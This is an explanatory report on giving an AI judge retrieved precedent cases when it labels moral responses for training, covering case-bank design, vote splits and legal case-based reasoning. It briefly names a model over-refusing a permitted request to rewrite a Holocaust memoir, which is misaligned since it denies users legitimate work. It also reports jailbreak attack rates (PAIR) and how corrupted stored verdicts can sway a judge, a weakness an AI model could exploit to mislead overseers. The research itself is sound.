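# Retrieving similar precedent cases when an AI judge labels moral responses

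## AI feedback on moral questions, and what retrieving past cases adds

Developers can train one language model, the *policy*, on the judgments of another, the *judge*. The judge labels or scores responses, and training pushes the policy toward responses the judge rates more highly. Researchers call this AI feedback because the judge's labels replace labels from people. On moral questions, the judge usually works from written principles about honesty, harm or fairness, but these often don't settle the case. One remedy, borrowed from the common law, is to search for the most similar past cases and give them to the judge, along with their verdicts, before it decides.

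Suppose a user's father is dying, and his estranged son has not forgiven him. The user asks for help telling the father that the son does forgive him, and the policy drafts the message. It is hard to say whether the judge should approve the draft, because it may comfort a man in his last days but is also a lie about the thing he cares about most.

### From labels to a reward signal

AI feedback developed from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and a model learns from their choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a policy as a probability distribution over the responses $y$ it might produce for a prompt $x$. Training shifts probability toward responses with a high reward $r(x, y)$. Developers can't measure that reward directly for a moral answer, so they estimate it from labels in one of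 two ways.

The older route puts a *reward model* between the judge and the policy. The judge sees a prompt with two candidate responses and picks the better one. From a large set of such choices, developers train a further network to give any single response a numerical score. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, took the judge's preference from the probabilities it assigned to answering "1" or "2", which yields soft labels such as 0.6 against 0.4. They ran every pair twice with the order reversed and averaged the results, because the order of presentation biased the judge. The reward model then learns scores whose differences reproduce the labels, according to the standard formula for paired comparisons:

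$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

A label of 0.6 corresponds to a score gap of about 0.41, and a label of 0.9 to a gap of about 2.2. Only the gaps matter, so adding the same amount to every score has no effect. Finally, the policy is trained to raise its expected score minus a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Without the penalty, it may drift toward responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

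The other route drops the reward model, and the judge scores each response while training runs. Lee and colleagues prompted it for a rating from 1 to 10, weighted each rating by the probability the judge gave it,

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \cdot P(i \mid y, x)$$

and rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. This avoids a weakness of reward models, which learn from responses the policy produced early on and go stale as the policy changes. The price is that the judge has to run throughout training.

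Both routes work, at least on ordinary tasks. Human raters preferred summaries from a policy trained on AI labels to those of a supervised baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels, a difference within statistical noise. In a dialogue task about harmlessness, raters found 88% of the AI-trained policy's replies harmless, compared with 76% of the human-trained policy's. Direct scoring beat a reward model trained on labels from a judge of the same size in 60% of comparisons. None of these tasks required the judge to weigh one moral consideration against another. The results therefore support AI labels as a training signal but don't show whether the labels are right on hard moral cases.

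*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses direct scoring to train a policy. The policy produces eight responses to each query, and training rewards each response relative to the others in its group. If all eight receive the same reward, the policy learns nothing from them. Suppose the policy drafts the lie in six replies to the forgiveness request and proposes a truthful message in the other two. If the judge approves all eight, there is no training signal. If it gives the lies 0 and the truthful replies 1, the lies fall below the group average of 0.25 and the truthful replies rise above it, so training makes the lies less likely and the truthful replies more likely. Reversing the labels would make training favor the lies.

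### What written principles leave open

Steering a judge by written principles goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, which replaced human labels for harmlessness with roughly ten principles in plain language. In a supervised phase, a model used these principles to criticise and rewrite its own replies to harmful prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewrites. In the reinforcement learning phase, a judge chose between two responses according to a principle. A reward model learned from those choices and from human labels for helpfulness, and its score became the reward. The researchers called the list of principles a constitution, and from the start it also included a few worked examples for the judge's prompt.

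He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that the instruction to be as helpful as possible often conflicts with rules about safety, and that concern for humanity's long-run future can conflict with respect for personal autonomy. In the 2022 method, the system drew a principle at random for each comparison. The outcome for the forgiveness message could therefore depend on whether the system drew a principle about honesty, which counts against the lie, or one about kindness, which counts in its favor.

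The wording is also vague. A judge told to minimise harm may count only physical injury, or may include emotional harm, and He and colleagues warn that it can switch between these readings unpredictably. The word "harm" does not settle whether a false message harms a father who dies comforted by it. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart held that every rule in ordinary language applies clearly to some cases and uncertainly to others, a property he called open texture. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), an essay that compares AI models with courts, applies Hart's point to AI constitutions.

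A judge that knows what each principle means still needs to know how much weight to give it. For example, "be honest" and "be kind" don't specify how much comfort would justify a lie. Caputo argues that a constitution for AI needs higher-order principles for trading off the others, and notes that nobody has established how best to build them into a model.

AI judges do disagree. He and colleagues had five open models check real conversations against 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one of the five dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about universal equality, this happened in more than 85%. Many of the conversations probably had little to do with equality, so some of the disagreement may be about whether the rule applied at all.

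Stronger models and a longer document did not remove the problem. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models of the time OpenAI's full published specification for model behavior and had them judge 5,000 responses. Pairs of judges agreed between 67.5% and 76.8% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means unanimity, was 0.42. After checking the disagreements, the researchers attributed most of them to different readings of the principles and fewer to oversight or error. In one scenario, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the refusal as the conduct of a conscientious employee, while Claude 4 Sonnet faulted it because the specification allows users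 to transform their own content. The study's prompts deliberately set values against each other, so its figures overstate disagreement on everyday traffic, but they are relevant to moral dilemmas, which involve the same kind of conflict.

The person or system labeling the responses uses discretion to fill these gaps. *Mind the Gap* (2026), summarizing earlier work by Buyl and colleagues, reports that annotators and training algorithms have to decide what to do when principles conflict or give too little guidance, and that their choices affect how responses are ranked.

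An obvious reply is to write better principles. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), models from different vendors judge the same conversations. When they disagree, an AI tool identifies the section of the constitution responsible and drafts a revision, which a human accepts or rejects. Each round makes an implicit ruling explicit. He and colleagues likewise found that rewriting ambiguous rules made judges more consistent.

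The approach is a serious rival to retrieval. Both start from a disputed case and a human decision on it, but a patch keeps only a general clause and discards the facts. A patch for the forgiveness message might permit comforting falsehoods to the dying when nobody profits. It would help with another deathbed case but give little guidance on lying to a frightened child before surgery. Where people can state the reason for a decision in general terms, a clause is shorter and easier to inspect than a collection of cases. Where they agree on the verdict but not the reason, they can still store the case even though they can't write a clause.

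### Principles as statutes, cases as precedents

In law, statutes state general rules, and decided cases show how the rules apply to particular facts. He and colleagues liken writing a constitution to legislation, judging responses under it to adjudication, and updating the policy's weights to enforcement. Courts limit their own discretion through *stare decisis*, the doctrine that they should follow earlier rulings. The training pipelines that He and colleagues examined had no counterpart to this doctrine. Their experiments imitated other legal devices, namely clarifying rules and using canons of interpretation, but not precedent.

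To show what precedent might add, Caputo imagines two models facing the same new case. One has principles of justice and fairness, and applies whatever those words mean in its training data. The other has a collection of just and fair decisions, and extends the pattern it finds in them. Caputo expects the second model to be more predictable, because people selected the decisions and can see what content they give to the words. But it still relies on its own sense of justice to interpret them, and any two cases are alike and different in countless ways, a point Caputo takes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. With precedents, the judge no longer has to define "harm" in the abstract, but there must be some way to decide which similarities matter.

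An *in-context example* is a worked example in a model's prompt. It affects only the answer to that prompt and doesn't change the model's weights. Lee and colleagues' prompt had a slot for such examples between the instructions and the responses being compared. Each example had an input, two responses, a preference label and sometimes a rationale, and the researchers picked them by hand to cover a range of topics. *Retrieval* replaces the hand-picked set with a search that fetches the most similar entries from a store for each new item.

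A formula makes the difference exact. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, define a language-model judge as a function

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

where $x$ is the item under evaluation (here a prompt with its response), $C$ is the context supplied with it, such as rubrics, references and demonstrations, and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. With fixed examples, $C$ is the same for every item. With retrieval, $C$ depends on $x$, so two similar responses can reach the same judge with different cases beside them.

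Case-based reasoning, a branch of AI older than language models, solves a new problem by finding similar solved ones and reusing their solutions. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, study the modern version, in which a language model rules on refund, warranty and insurance requests using both the written policy and past decisions. They call the new request the *target* and each earlier case shown with it a *precedent*, terms that suit moral cases equally well. A precedent includes the facts of the case and the recorded decision, which can be wrong. They also report a result from case law grounding, a method by Chen and Zhang, in which precedents brought decisions closer to the ground truth than high-level rules did in most of the communities studied.

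### The procedure, applied to the forgiveness message

For a judge of moral responses, the process runs as follows.

1. Form a query from the target, meaning the user's prompt and the policy's response. The query may be the full text or a short statement of the morally relevant facts.
2. Search the *case bank*, the store of decided cases, and fetch the $k$ cases most similar to the query. The number $k$ is the *retrieval window*.
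3. Drop the cases that do not apply, for instance those that share a setting with the target and raise a different moral question.
4. Show the judge the remaining cases, with their facts and *stored verdicts*, alongside the principles and the target.
5. Record the judge's label and the cases it saw. If a stored verdict later turns out to be mistaken, this record identifies the labels that the mistake may have affected.

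Suppose the bank holds three cases.

| Case | Facts | Stored verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | A truthful farewell letter to a dying father | Approved |
| B | A carer tells a woman with dementia that her dead husband is at work | Approved, 7 to 3 |
| C | The same false message of forgiveness, sent so that the father changes his will | Rejected |

With $k = 3$, the search returns all three cases. Case A shares a dying father and a heartfelt message with the target, but it contains no lie, so a careful filter would remove it. Otherwise, the prompt would contain two approvals and one rejection, and one of the approvals would have no bearing on deception.

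Cases B and C then support opposite labels. Case C matches the target in almost everything except the motive. If the sender's gain made that message wrong, its rejection does not apply to a user who wants only to comfort. Case B has the kind motive, but the woman has dementia, and even so three of the ten votes went against the lie. Its approval does not extend to a father whose mind is clear if her condition excused the lie. The precedents do not settle the matter, but they narrow a clash between honesty and kindness to the questions of whether anyone gains and whether the deceived person could cope with the truth. A reviewer can check the judge's answer to each.

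The retrieved cases appear only in the judge's prompt, so they can affect the policy only through the judge's labels. In direct scoring, each label is a single number for one response. With a reward model, the effect is more indirect, because the reward model is trained on many labels without the cases used to produce them.

### Whether anyone has trained a model on cases

Caputo wrote that the case-based approach of a University of Washington project had not yet been used to train or align a language model. The team collects legal and ethical cases, asks experts which features matter, generates variants that differ in those features, and gathers public judgments on them. Caputo noted that the researchers intended to use the resulting repository in training. The essay appeared online in May 2026, but according to its footnotes it was originally written in the spring of 2024.

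That claim no longer held in general when the essay appeared. In January 2026, Jin, Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, drew the same comparison with statutes and precedents and trained two open eight-billion-parameter models on that basis. Each model received 500 harmful requests, along with a short safety code and illustrative cases, and reasoned about each request before answering. Reinforcement learning then scored compliance −1, a bare refusal 0 and a refusal with reasons 1. Under PAIR, an automated method for getting past a model's safeguards, the attack success rate on one benchmark fell from 44.4% to 20.4% for LLaMA-3-8B and from 84.0% to 76.2% for Deepthought-8B. The share of safe requests the models answered rose slightly, from 88.0% to 89.1% and from 88.8% to 91.2% respectively.

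Jin and colleagues also compared a long, detailed code with a short code plus cases. The same attack succeeded against LLaMA-3-8B 38.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning from the detailed code, and 30.5% of the time after fine-tuning on the short code with cases. Because the second condition both added cases and shortened the code, it is unclear whether the cases alone caused the difference.

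Their design also differs from a judge that consults precedents. The task was to refuse dangerous requests, and the training data fixed the right answer in advance and contained nothing like the forgiveness message. The cases guided the policy's own reasoning, while the reward came from checking whether the policy refused and gave reasons. The researchers chose not to use a judge model for that step. Yao and colleagues do study a model that uses retrieved cases to make decisions, but they train nothing on those decisions. Neither study trains a policy on the labels of a judge that retrieves moral precedents, so Caputo's remark still appears to hold for that narrower combination.

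## What the case bank stores and how it is kept up

A judge that consults precedents can use only what the bank recorded about them. For a moral case, eight things are worth recording. Filled in for the dementia case, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A carer asks what to say when a woman with dementia asks for her dead husband |
| Response | Tell her that he is at work |
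| Verdict | Approved |
| Votes | 7 for, 3 against |
| Reasons | For: the truth would cause fresh grief every time. Against: she is owed an honest answer |
| Deciders | Ten members of the public |
| Principles | Honesty and kindness, as worded at the time |
| Date | March 2026 |

Each case stores the prompt with the response because the same reply can be right in one conversation and wrong in another. The last three fields help someone check whether a verdict still holds. For example, a maintainer who rewrites the honesty principle needs to find the cases decided under the old wording.

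Existing systems record less. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's moderation classifier of the same name, which stores a prompt, a label, an explanation and an embedding, the list of numbers that lets a program compare texts by distance. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes an image filter that stores the image, a caption, the label, a rationale and the policy applied. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CaseLaw, a moderation system from the social media company Xiaohongshu that stores the original post, a structured summary, an embedding, a label, a rationale and a similarity threshold. A stored case counts toward a decision only if its similarity to the new post meets that case's threshold. None of the three systems records the votes, the people who cast them or the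 date.

### What a 7 to 3 vote contains

If the bank stores the dementia case only as "approved", the entry looks the same as one that all ten people approved. Losing the vote split can change an outcome. Suppose a search returns two cases approved 6 to 4 and one rejected 9 to 1. Two of the three verdicts are approvals, but the average approval rate is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.1)/3, or 0.43, which leans toward rejection.

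A *soft label* keeps this information by storing the share of votes for approval, here 7/10 = 0.7. The judge's prompt can then state that seven of ten people approved. Developers can also use the soft label to train or test the judge. If the judge gives approval a probability $p$, the standard loss is

$$L(p) = -0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln(1 - p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. With a plain "approved", the loss is $-\ln p$, which keeps falling as $p$ approaches 1. The best score then goes to a judge that is certain about a question on which people were divided.

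The bank should keep the vote counts as well as the ratio. Seven votes out of ten and 70 out of 100 both give 0.7, but the larger vote is much stronger evidence. If the public were evenly divided, about a third of ten-person panels would still split at least 7 to 3 in one direction or the other.

Moderation teams tend to treat disagreement as error. Twenty expert moderators labeled the posts for Lu and colleagues in five rounds. Each round included a blind second review of a random 10% of the labels, and the moderators had to redo their work unless agreement exceeded 95%. This rule makes sense for a platform enforcing a single policy, but in a bank of moral cases it would discard the three votes against lying to the woman with dementia, which are part of the poll's result.

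### Building a bank from people's judgments

The University of Washington project that Caputo mentioned began with legal advice. For *Case Repositories* (2023), Feng, Chen and colleagues collected 33 seed cases, many from Reddit's legal advice forum. In one, the owner of a free mobile game sells user data, runs ads and wants a legal strategy.

In August 2023, 20 legal experts discussed the cases in six online workshops. They considered which kind of AI reply would suit each case: a policy warning, a refusal, general advice, a specific answer with facts, or a follow-up question. The researchers recorded the factors that the experts' choices depended on. For the mobile game, these included where the company operates, whether minors play, what data it collects, and whether its advertisers also collect data.

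GPT-4 then generated new cases by varying one dimension at a time. For the advertisers, it wrote one version in which they collect no data, one in which they collect data separately, and one in which they share it with the company. In the last step, members of the public rate each of the five replies from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also edit generated cases that contain nonsensical details.

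The same procedure could produce versions of the forgiveness message that differ in whether the sender gains, whether the father's mind is clear, and whether he asked directly. Pairs of cases that differ in only one fact show whether that fact changes the verdict, and ordinary user traffic would rarely contain such pairs.

Turning the ratings into verdicts requires deciding whether an average of 3 counts as approval. That choice could reverse many entries, so the bank should keep the ratings themselves. Feng and colleagues also warn that a case may be a weak precedent if people don't care much about the outcome or if the description lacks key details. Either problem could produce a 7 to 3 vote, as could moral disagreement. If a missing detail caused the split, adding it and polling again should bring the votes closer to agreement, whereas a split caused by conflicting values should persist.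 The paper proposes and illustrates this process but doesn't test whether a judge decides better with the resulting bank.

### What written reasons add

A bank can store a written critique with each verdict. Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, tested whether this helps. One model answered a question. A second model, the critic, received the correct answer and wrote a critique in three parts. The *assertion* restated the correct answer and said whether the first model had found it. The *rationale* explained why, and the *reflection* drew a lesson for similar questions. The assertion came first because critics sometimes kept their own wrong answer even after seeing the right one.

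For each new question, the system retrieved the five most similar stored questions, with either their labels alone or both labels and critiques. Three tasks were factual: ranking items by several conditions, identifying which paper a medical article cites, and judging medical statements. The other four asked whether a particular user would choose a given game, book, anime or film. The table shows percent accuracy for three of the five models tested, each using its own critiques.

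| Task | GPT-4o-mini: labels → with critiques | o4-mini: labels → with critiques | Llama 3.1 8B: labels → with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 65.2 → 65.2 | 90.0 → 80.8 | 78.4 → 89.2 |
| Citations | 84.4 → 83.6 | 91.6 → 89.2 | 83.6 → 64.4 |
| Medical statements | 63.2 → 62.0 | 66.8 → 64.8 | 66.4 → 58.8 |
| Games | 57.6 → 62.7 | 60.0 → 60.6 | 61.8 → 55.5 |
| Books | 55.2 → 53.8 | 49.7 → 50.5 | 53.2 → 52.0 |
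| Anime | 51.1 → 54.4 | 63.9 → 68.1 | 60.3 → 54.1 |
| Films | 53.2 → 57.7 | 59.3 → 60.7 | 54.7 → 52.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 24.8 points comes from another model, Mixtral 8x22B, whose accuracy on the ranking task rose from 60.8% to 85.6% when it was given critiques written by the stronger o4-mini and a summary of all the critiques. In the paper's table, critiques usually improved the two OpenAI models' preference predictions by only a few points, and they made Llama worse on six of the seven tasks. Moral verdicts resemble the preference tasks in that a model can't look up how a particular group of people voted. Critiques may therefore help a capable judge a little, but a developer would have to test this for each judge.

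Reasons also make a wrong verdict more persuasive. Hassell and colleagues gave models either the right answer to the question at hand or a deliberately wrong one, and measured the difference in accuracy. For GPT-4o-mini on the citation task, the difference was 6.4 points with the answer alone and 40.0 with a matching critique added. On the preference tasks, where the model had little knowledge of its own to check the answer against, the difference was 100 points even without a critique.

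Yang and colleagues had a model write the reasons without first seeing the correct label, and kept an entry only if the model's verdict matched that label. They found that this reduced invented justifications. But the method leaves out any case the model still gets wrong after a second attempt, and a judge most needs precedents for those cases. People building a moral case bank can avoid both problems by asking the voters for their reasons.

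### Class-RAG, and how fast an edit takes effect

Class-RAG screens prompts for image generators. Chen and colleagues built its library from CoPro, a dataset that groups safe and unsafe prompts by concept. For each concept, they used K-means to sort the safe prompts into seven clusters and the unsafe prompts into another seven. This algorithm assigns each item to the nearest of several center points, moves each center to the average of its items, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The researchers kept the prompt at the center of each cluster, which gave 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe entries. A larger model then wrote an explanation for each entry.

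Clustering gives broad coverage with few entries, but it selects typical cases. A moral case bank built this way could easily miss borderline ones, such as a comforting lie that also leads someone to change their will.

For each new prompt, the system retrieves the two nearest safe and two nearest unsafe entries. A version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned to use such examples then outputs the probability that the prompt is unsafe.

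The researchers measured performance by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. *Precision* is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, and *recall* is the share of unsafe prompts that the system flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises recall and usually lowers precision. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it is 1 if every unsafe prompt scores above every safe one. Suppose five prompts, ordered from highest score to lowest, are unsafe, safe, unsafe, safe, safe. Precision is 1 when the system has found the first unsafe prompt and 2/3 when it has found both, so the area is about (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. Random scores give an area close to the share of unsafe prompts in the data.

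On CoPro's test set, Class-RAG and a fine-tuned Llama without retrieval both scored 1.000. When the researchers also disguised the prompts with typos, inserted characters and similar tricks, Class-RAG averaged 0.938 and the fine-tuned Llama averaged 0.908.

Retrieval made a much larger difference on unfamiliar data. On I2P++, a dataset from another source, Class-RAG averaged 0.235 with its original library. After the researchers added 1,691 outside cases, without retraining, the average rose to 0.677. The paper's results table lists 0.912, but the rows above that figure average 0.676. On Unsafe Diffusion, a dataset more like CoPro, the average rose from 0.914 to 0.974.

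Most of the improvement came from the first few additions. The I2P++ average was already 0.501 with 212 outside cases, and it rose to 0.554 with 425 and 0.577 with 850. Showing the classifier more examples at once also improved results, from 0.632 with two to 0.677 with four and 0.721 with eight.

These gains come from a favorable setting. The 1,691 added cases came from the validation portions of the two test datasets, so they closely matched the targets. I2P++ also takes its unsafe prompts from one collection and its safe ones from a set of photo captions, so some of the improvement may come from recognizing each collection's style. The result shows that filling a known gap can work very well, but moral questions from real users won't match the bank as closely.

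In another experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the library's examples but swapped every label and removed the explanations. The classifier reversed its verdict on 99.49% of the safe prompts and 12.29% of the unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to Llama's safety training, which had already taught the model to recognize unsafe content. A judge probably has no training that firm on whether to comfort a dying man with a lie, so a corrupted entry could sway it in either direction.

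Edits to the case bank take effect within minutes to hours, whereas retraining takes days to weeks. Edits can therefore correct or corrupt a judge quickly. The classifier was a small model from 2024, but wrong stored verdicts also influence current models.

### Later classifiers

Several later systems also replace retraining with edits to a store, but they retrieve different things. The system in *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) looks up policy text, and editing the documents extends hate-speech protection to more groups or withdraws it. KNNGuard and SALLIE, which *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) describes, search for neighbors among a model's internal activations and need no trained classifier. Yang and colleagues retrieve whole precedents. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.584 when the prompt listed all the policies and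 rose to 0.726 with retrieved precedents instead.

CaseLaw relies most on its case bank, because the 16 nearest cases vote on the final decision, provided they meet their thresholds, and no language model is involved in that step. Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women and held back 5,000 for testing. A policy change altered the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. After the maintainers updated the affected cases, CaseLaw's average recall was 82.8%, compared with 83.9% under the old policy. Class-RAG's fell from 78.6% to 66.1%, although its library was also editable, probably because fine-tuning had built the old policy into its classifier's weights. If so, updating a bank can't fully update a judge whose training conflicts with the new policy.

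Retrieval doesn't always beat training on the same kind of data. *CARO* (Wu, Lu and Mou, 2026) compared methods on Chinese moderation data with many ambiguous cases. Class-RAG averaged an F1 of 75.5, while plain fine-tuning reached 84.2. The paper's own method scored 89.2. It trains a model to reason from analogous cases, which the model then generates itself instead of retrieving them from a bank. Changing its precedents requires retraining, so it can't be updated as quickly as a case bank.

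### Gaps, contradictions and overruled cases

A search always returns something, even when nothing in the bank is relevant. CaseLaw therefore sends a post to a human reviewer if no retrieved case meets its threshold. Feng and colleagues would add such a query to the repository as a new case. Together, these steps let maintainers routinely find and fill gaps. Lu and colleagues advise keeping the labels balanced and limiting near-duplicates, because many copies of one case can outweigh better precedents and multiply the effect of a single labeling mistake.

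Contradictions are harder to handle. A classic method for nearest-neighbor classifiers is Wilson editing, which Dennis Wilson published in 1972. It compares each entry with its nearest neighbors, often three, and deletes the entry if most of them have a different label. This removes many labeling errors, but it can also remove real exceptions. In the three-case bank from the forgiveness example, case C, the lie told to change a will, has only two neighbors, both approved. Wilson editing would delete it, even though it is the bank's only rejection and its only warning about selfish motives. In a moral bank, it is safer to use the same test to choose cases for human review than to delete them automatically.

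*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that turns user corrections into general rules for an AI safety filter. When similar cases have different labels, the system writes narrower rules for each side. For example, whether it is acceptable to share that a friend attended a lecture may depend on whether the lecture was a public talk or a fringe event. Across three benchmarks, the full system reached an F1 of 0.962, and removing the narrow rules lowered it to 0.931.

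The same study bears on the choice between storing cases and writing general clauses. With accurate corrections, a system that stored general rules scored 0.936, and one that retrieved individual cases scored 0.891. When the researchers flipped 20% of the labels, the first fell to 0.857 and the second only to 0.863. A mistaken rule spreads to every decision it covers, while a mistaken case mostly affects its neighbors. LiSA itself held up best, at 0.917, because it withholds a general rule until enough evidence supports it. It models a rule's reliability as

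$$\theta \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1 + s,\; 1 + c)$$

where $s$ counts the cases that support the rule and $c$ those that contradict it, and it uses a cautious lower estimate of $\theta$. A rule with one success and no failures has a perfect record, but its 5% lower bound is only 0.22. After 20 successes the bound is 0.87.

Maintainers also have to decide what to do with overruled cases. MemAlign, a memory system for AI judges, deletes or overwrites outdated records. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) measured the risk of deleting facts from a model's memory. When the system identified outdated facts perfectly, deleting them raised accuracy by 0.186 to 0.230 across three models. At the lowest reliability tested, deletion reduced accuracy by 0.176 to 0.181. Deleting a needed fact by mistake did more harm than keeping an outdated one.

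Maintainers can keep an overruled case in the bank, mark it as overruled, link it to its replacement and exclude it from searches. Keeping the entry lets them trace the labels it affected.

### The judge's own labels as precedents

Adding the judge's own labels to the bank can compound errors, though it would supply thousands of cases for less money than human votes. Suppose the dementia verdict was a mistake. The judge retrieves it and approves a similar lie, and the system stores that approval. The next search returns both cases, and soon the bank contains several approvals that look independent but are all based on the same ten votes.

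Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, observed errors propagating this way in agents that reuse records of their own past work. They compared a fixed memory with three that grew: one stored everything, one stored what a language model approved, and one stored only what matched the known correct answer, as a stand-in for strict human review.

| Agent's task | Fixed memory | Store everything | Model-checked | Strictly checked |
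|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-record queries | 16.89% | 13.04% | 31.35% | 38.86% |
| Driving | 40.53% | 32.48% | 37.03% | 50.94% |
| Detecting network attacks | 60.25% | 60.00% | 60.67% | 63.33% |

Storing everything was worse than adding nothing on all three tasks, though barely on the last. Having a model check the entries helped a great deal with health records but left the driving agent below its fixed-memory baseline. A second AI model's approval is therefore not enough to make a judge's label a safe precedent.

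Cases that a model writes itself can help when reliable feedback comes from outside. Yin and Leake, in *Capturing LLM Cases for RAG Reuse*, stored models' answers to multiple-choice questions and told the models whether each answer was right. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 83.0% to 87.4% for GPT-4.1-nano and from 78.8% to 90.9% for Phi-4, but it barely changed for several other combinations of model and subject. Moral questions lack the answer key that these questions had, so people would have to supply the feedback, which brings back much of the work that self-labeling was meant to avoid.

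Removing a bad precedent later may not remove its influence. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that a faulty rule shapes an agent's actions, and the agent may then derive the same rule from the record of those actions. Deleting the original leaves the later versions in place. They found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account. Their remedy is to keep the records of what happened, write new guidance for each task and discard it afterwards. A moral case bank could likewise keep the facts and human votes permanently and have the judge reason afresh each time. If the bank also stores the judge's labels, each entry should list the precedents the judge saw, so that maintainers can find every entry that an overruled case may have influenced, directly or indirectly.

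There is little experience with maintaining case banks for AI judges. In their survey, You and colleagues found that most judges with a memory keep only short notes within a single evaluation, and few build up experience across cases. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes some useful safeguards from a safety system for AI agents. A stronger model labels new examples without seeing the guardrail's decision, and independent adjudicators then review the disagreements and a sample of the agreements. Whoever proposes a change to the system can't alter the labels or approve the proposal. Similarly, a moral bank could have people vote on a new case before they see the judge's label, and bar the judge from writing to the bank directly.

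## What makes two moral cases alike

Searching a case bank requires a standard of similarity. The legal doctrine of *stare decisis* requires courts to decide similar cases similarly, but *Case-based reasoning and law* (Rissland, Ashley and Branting, 2005) points out that the doctrine doesn't specify how to determine similarity, and that the answer can depend on a person's viewpoint and the outcome they want. For example, someone who likes the forgiveness message can compare it to the dementia case, while someone who dislikes it can compare it to the message sent to change a will.

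### Casuistry and paradigm cases

*Casuistry* judges a moral problem by comparing it with paradigm cases, in which the right verdict is clear, instead of deducing an answer from a general theory. Catholic theologians developed it into an elaborate practice in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and critics later used the word as an insult for clever excuse-making. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended the method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), and it gained a following in medical ethics. In their account, a casuist starts from a paradigm and examines how the new case differs in circumstances such as who acted, toward whom, with what motive and by what means. The more the circumstances differ from the paradigm, the less certain the verdict becomes.

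McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, summarize a five-step method by the medical ethicist Carson Strong. The reasoner identifies the relevant principles and the duties attached to people's roles, lists the possible actions, and works out which morally relevant facts can vary between cases of this type. For each action, the reasoner then finds a paradigm case in which that action would be justified. Finally, the reasoner asks which paradigm case the new case most resembles in those facts.

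For the forgiveness message, a paradigm for approval might be a paramedic who tells a dying driver that his daughter is safe, when she is already dead. Case C, the lie told to change a will, can be the paradigm for rejection. The father, like the driver, is dying and the lie comforts him, and the user, like the paramedic, wants nothing in return. But the driver has minutes to live, while the father may have days, long enough to phone his son and thank him. The comparison shows a fact that someone thinking only about honesty and kindness could easily miss.

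Vote counts can help maintainers find paradigms. The dementia case is a poor paradigm because three of the ten voters thought the lie was wrong. A unanimous case would be better. In the final step of Strong's procedure, the reasoner finds the closest paradigm, but the procedure doesn't specify how to measure closeness when the new case shares some facts with each paradigm.

### HYPO, CATO and the use of factors

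Researchers in AI and law made such comparisons explicit enough to program. In the 1980s, Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley developed HYPO, a program that generated arguments about the misuse of trade secrets. It described cases by *dimensions*, facts that strengthen or weaken one side by degrees. One dimension was the number of times a company had disclosed its own secret, and each disclosure weakened the company's claim that someone else had misused it. For a new dispute, HYPO retrieved relevant precedents, sorted them from most to least relevant, and chose the best ones for each side. It then produced an argument, a counterargument and a rebuttal, and tested each side's position by varying the facts.

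Ashley and a student, Vincent Aleven, built the successor system, CATO, around *factors*. A factor is a fact that is either present or absent and favors one side. CATO taught law students to argue from cases. Rissland and colleagues report that in a controlled experiment it taught the basic skills as effectively as an accomplished human instructor.

In CATO, a lawyer can cite a precedent if it has the outcome they want and shares at least one factor favoring that outcome with the current case. An opponent can *distinguish* the precedent by naming a factor that helped the winning side then and is missing now, or a new factor that favors the other side. By this standard, someone who approves of the forgiveness message can cite Case B, where the lie also comforts someone in distress, and someone who rejects it can cite Case C, which contains the same falsehood.

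CATO also grouped factors under broader reasons. The woman with dementia will forget the truth, and the father will soon die. Both facts could fall under the broader reason that the truth would do the listener little good, so the two cases match at that level even though their specific facts differ. CATO used its hierarchy to describe the same cases differently depending on which side it was arguing for. That is useful to a lawyer, but a judge needs a reason to prefer one level of description. According to a short account of CATO in *Abstracts of Poster Presentations*, people can't decide whether to rely on a system's advice until they understand why it treats one case as more relevant than another, so the choice of level should be visible.

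### When a precedent binds

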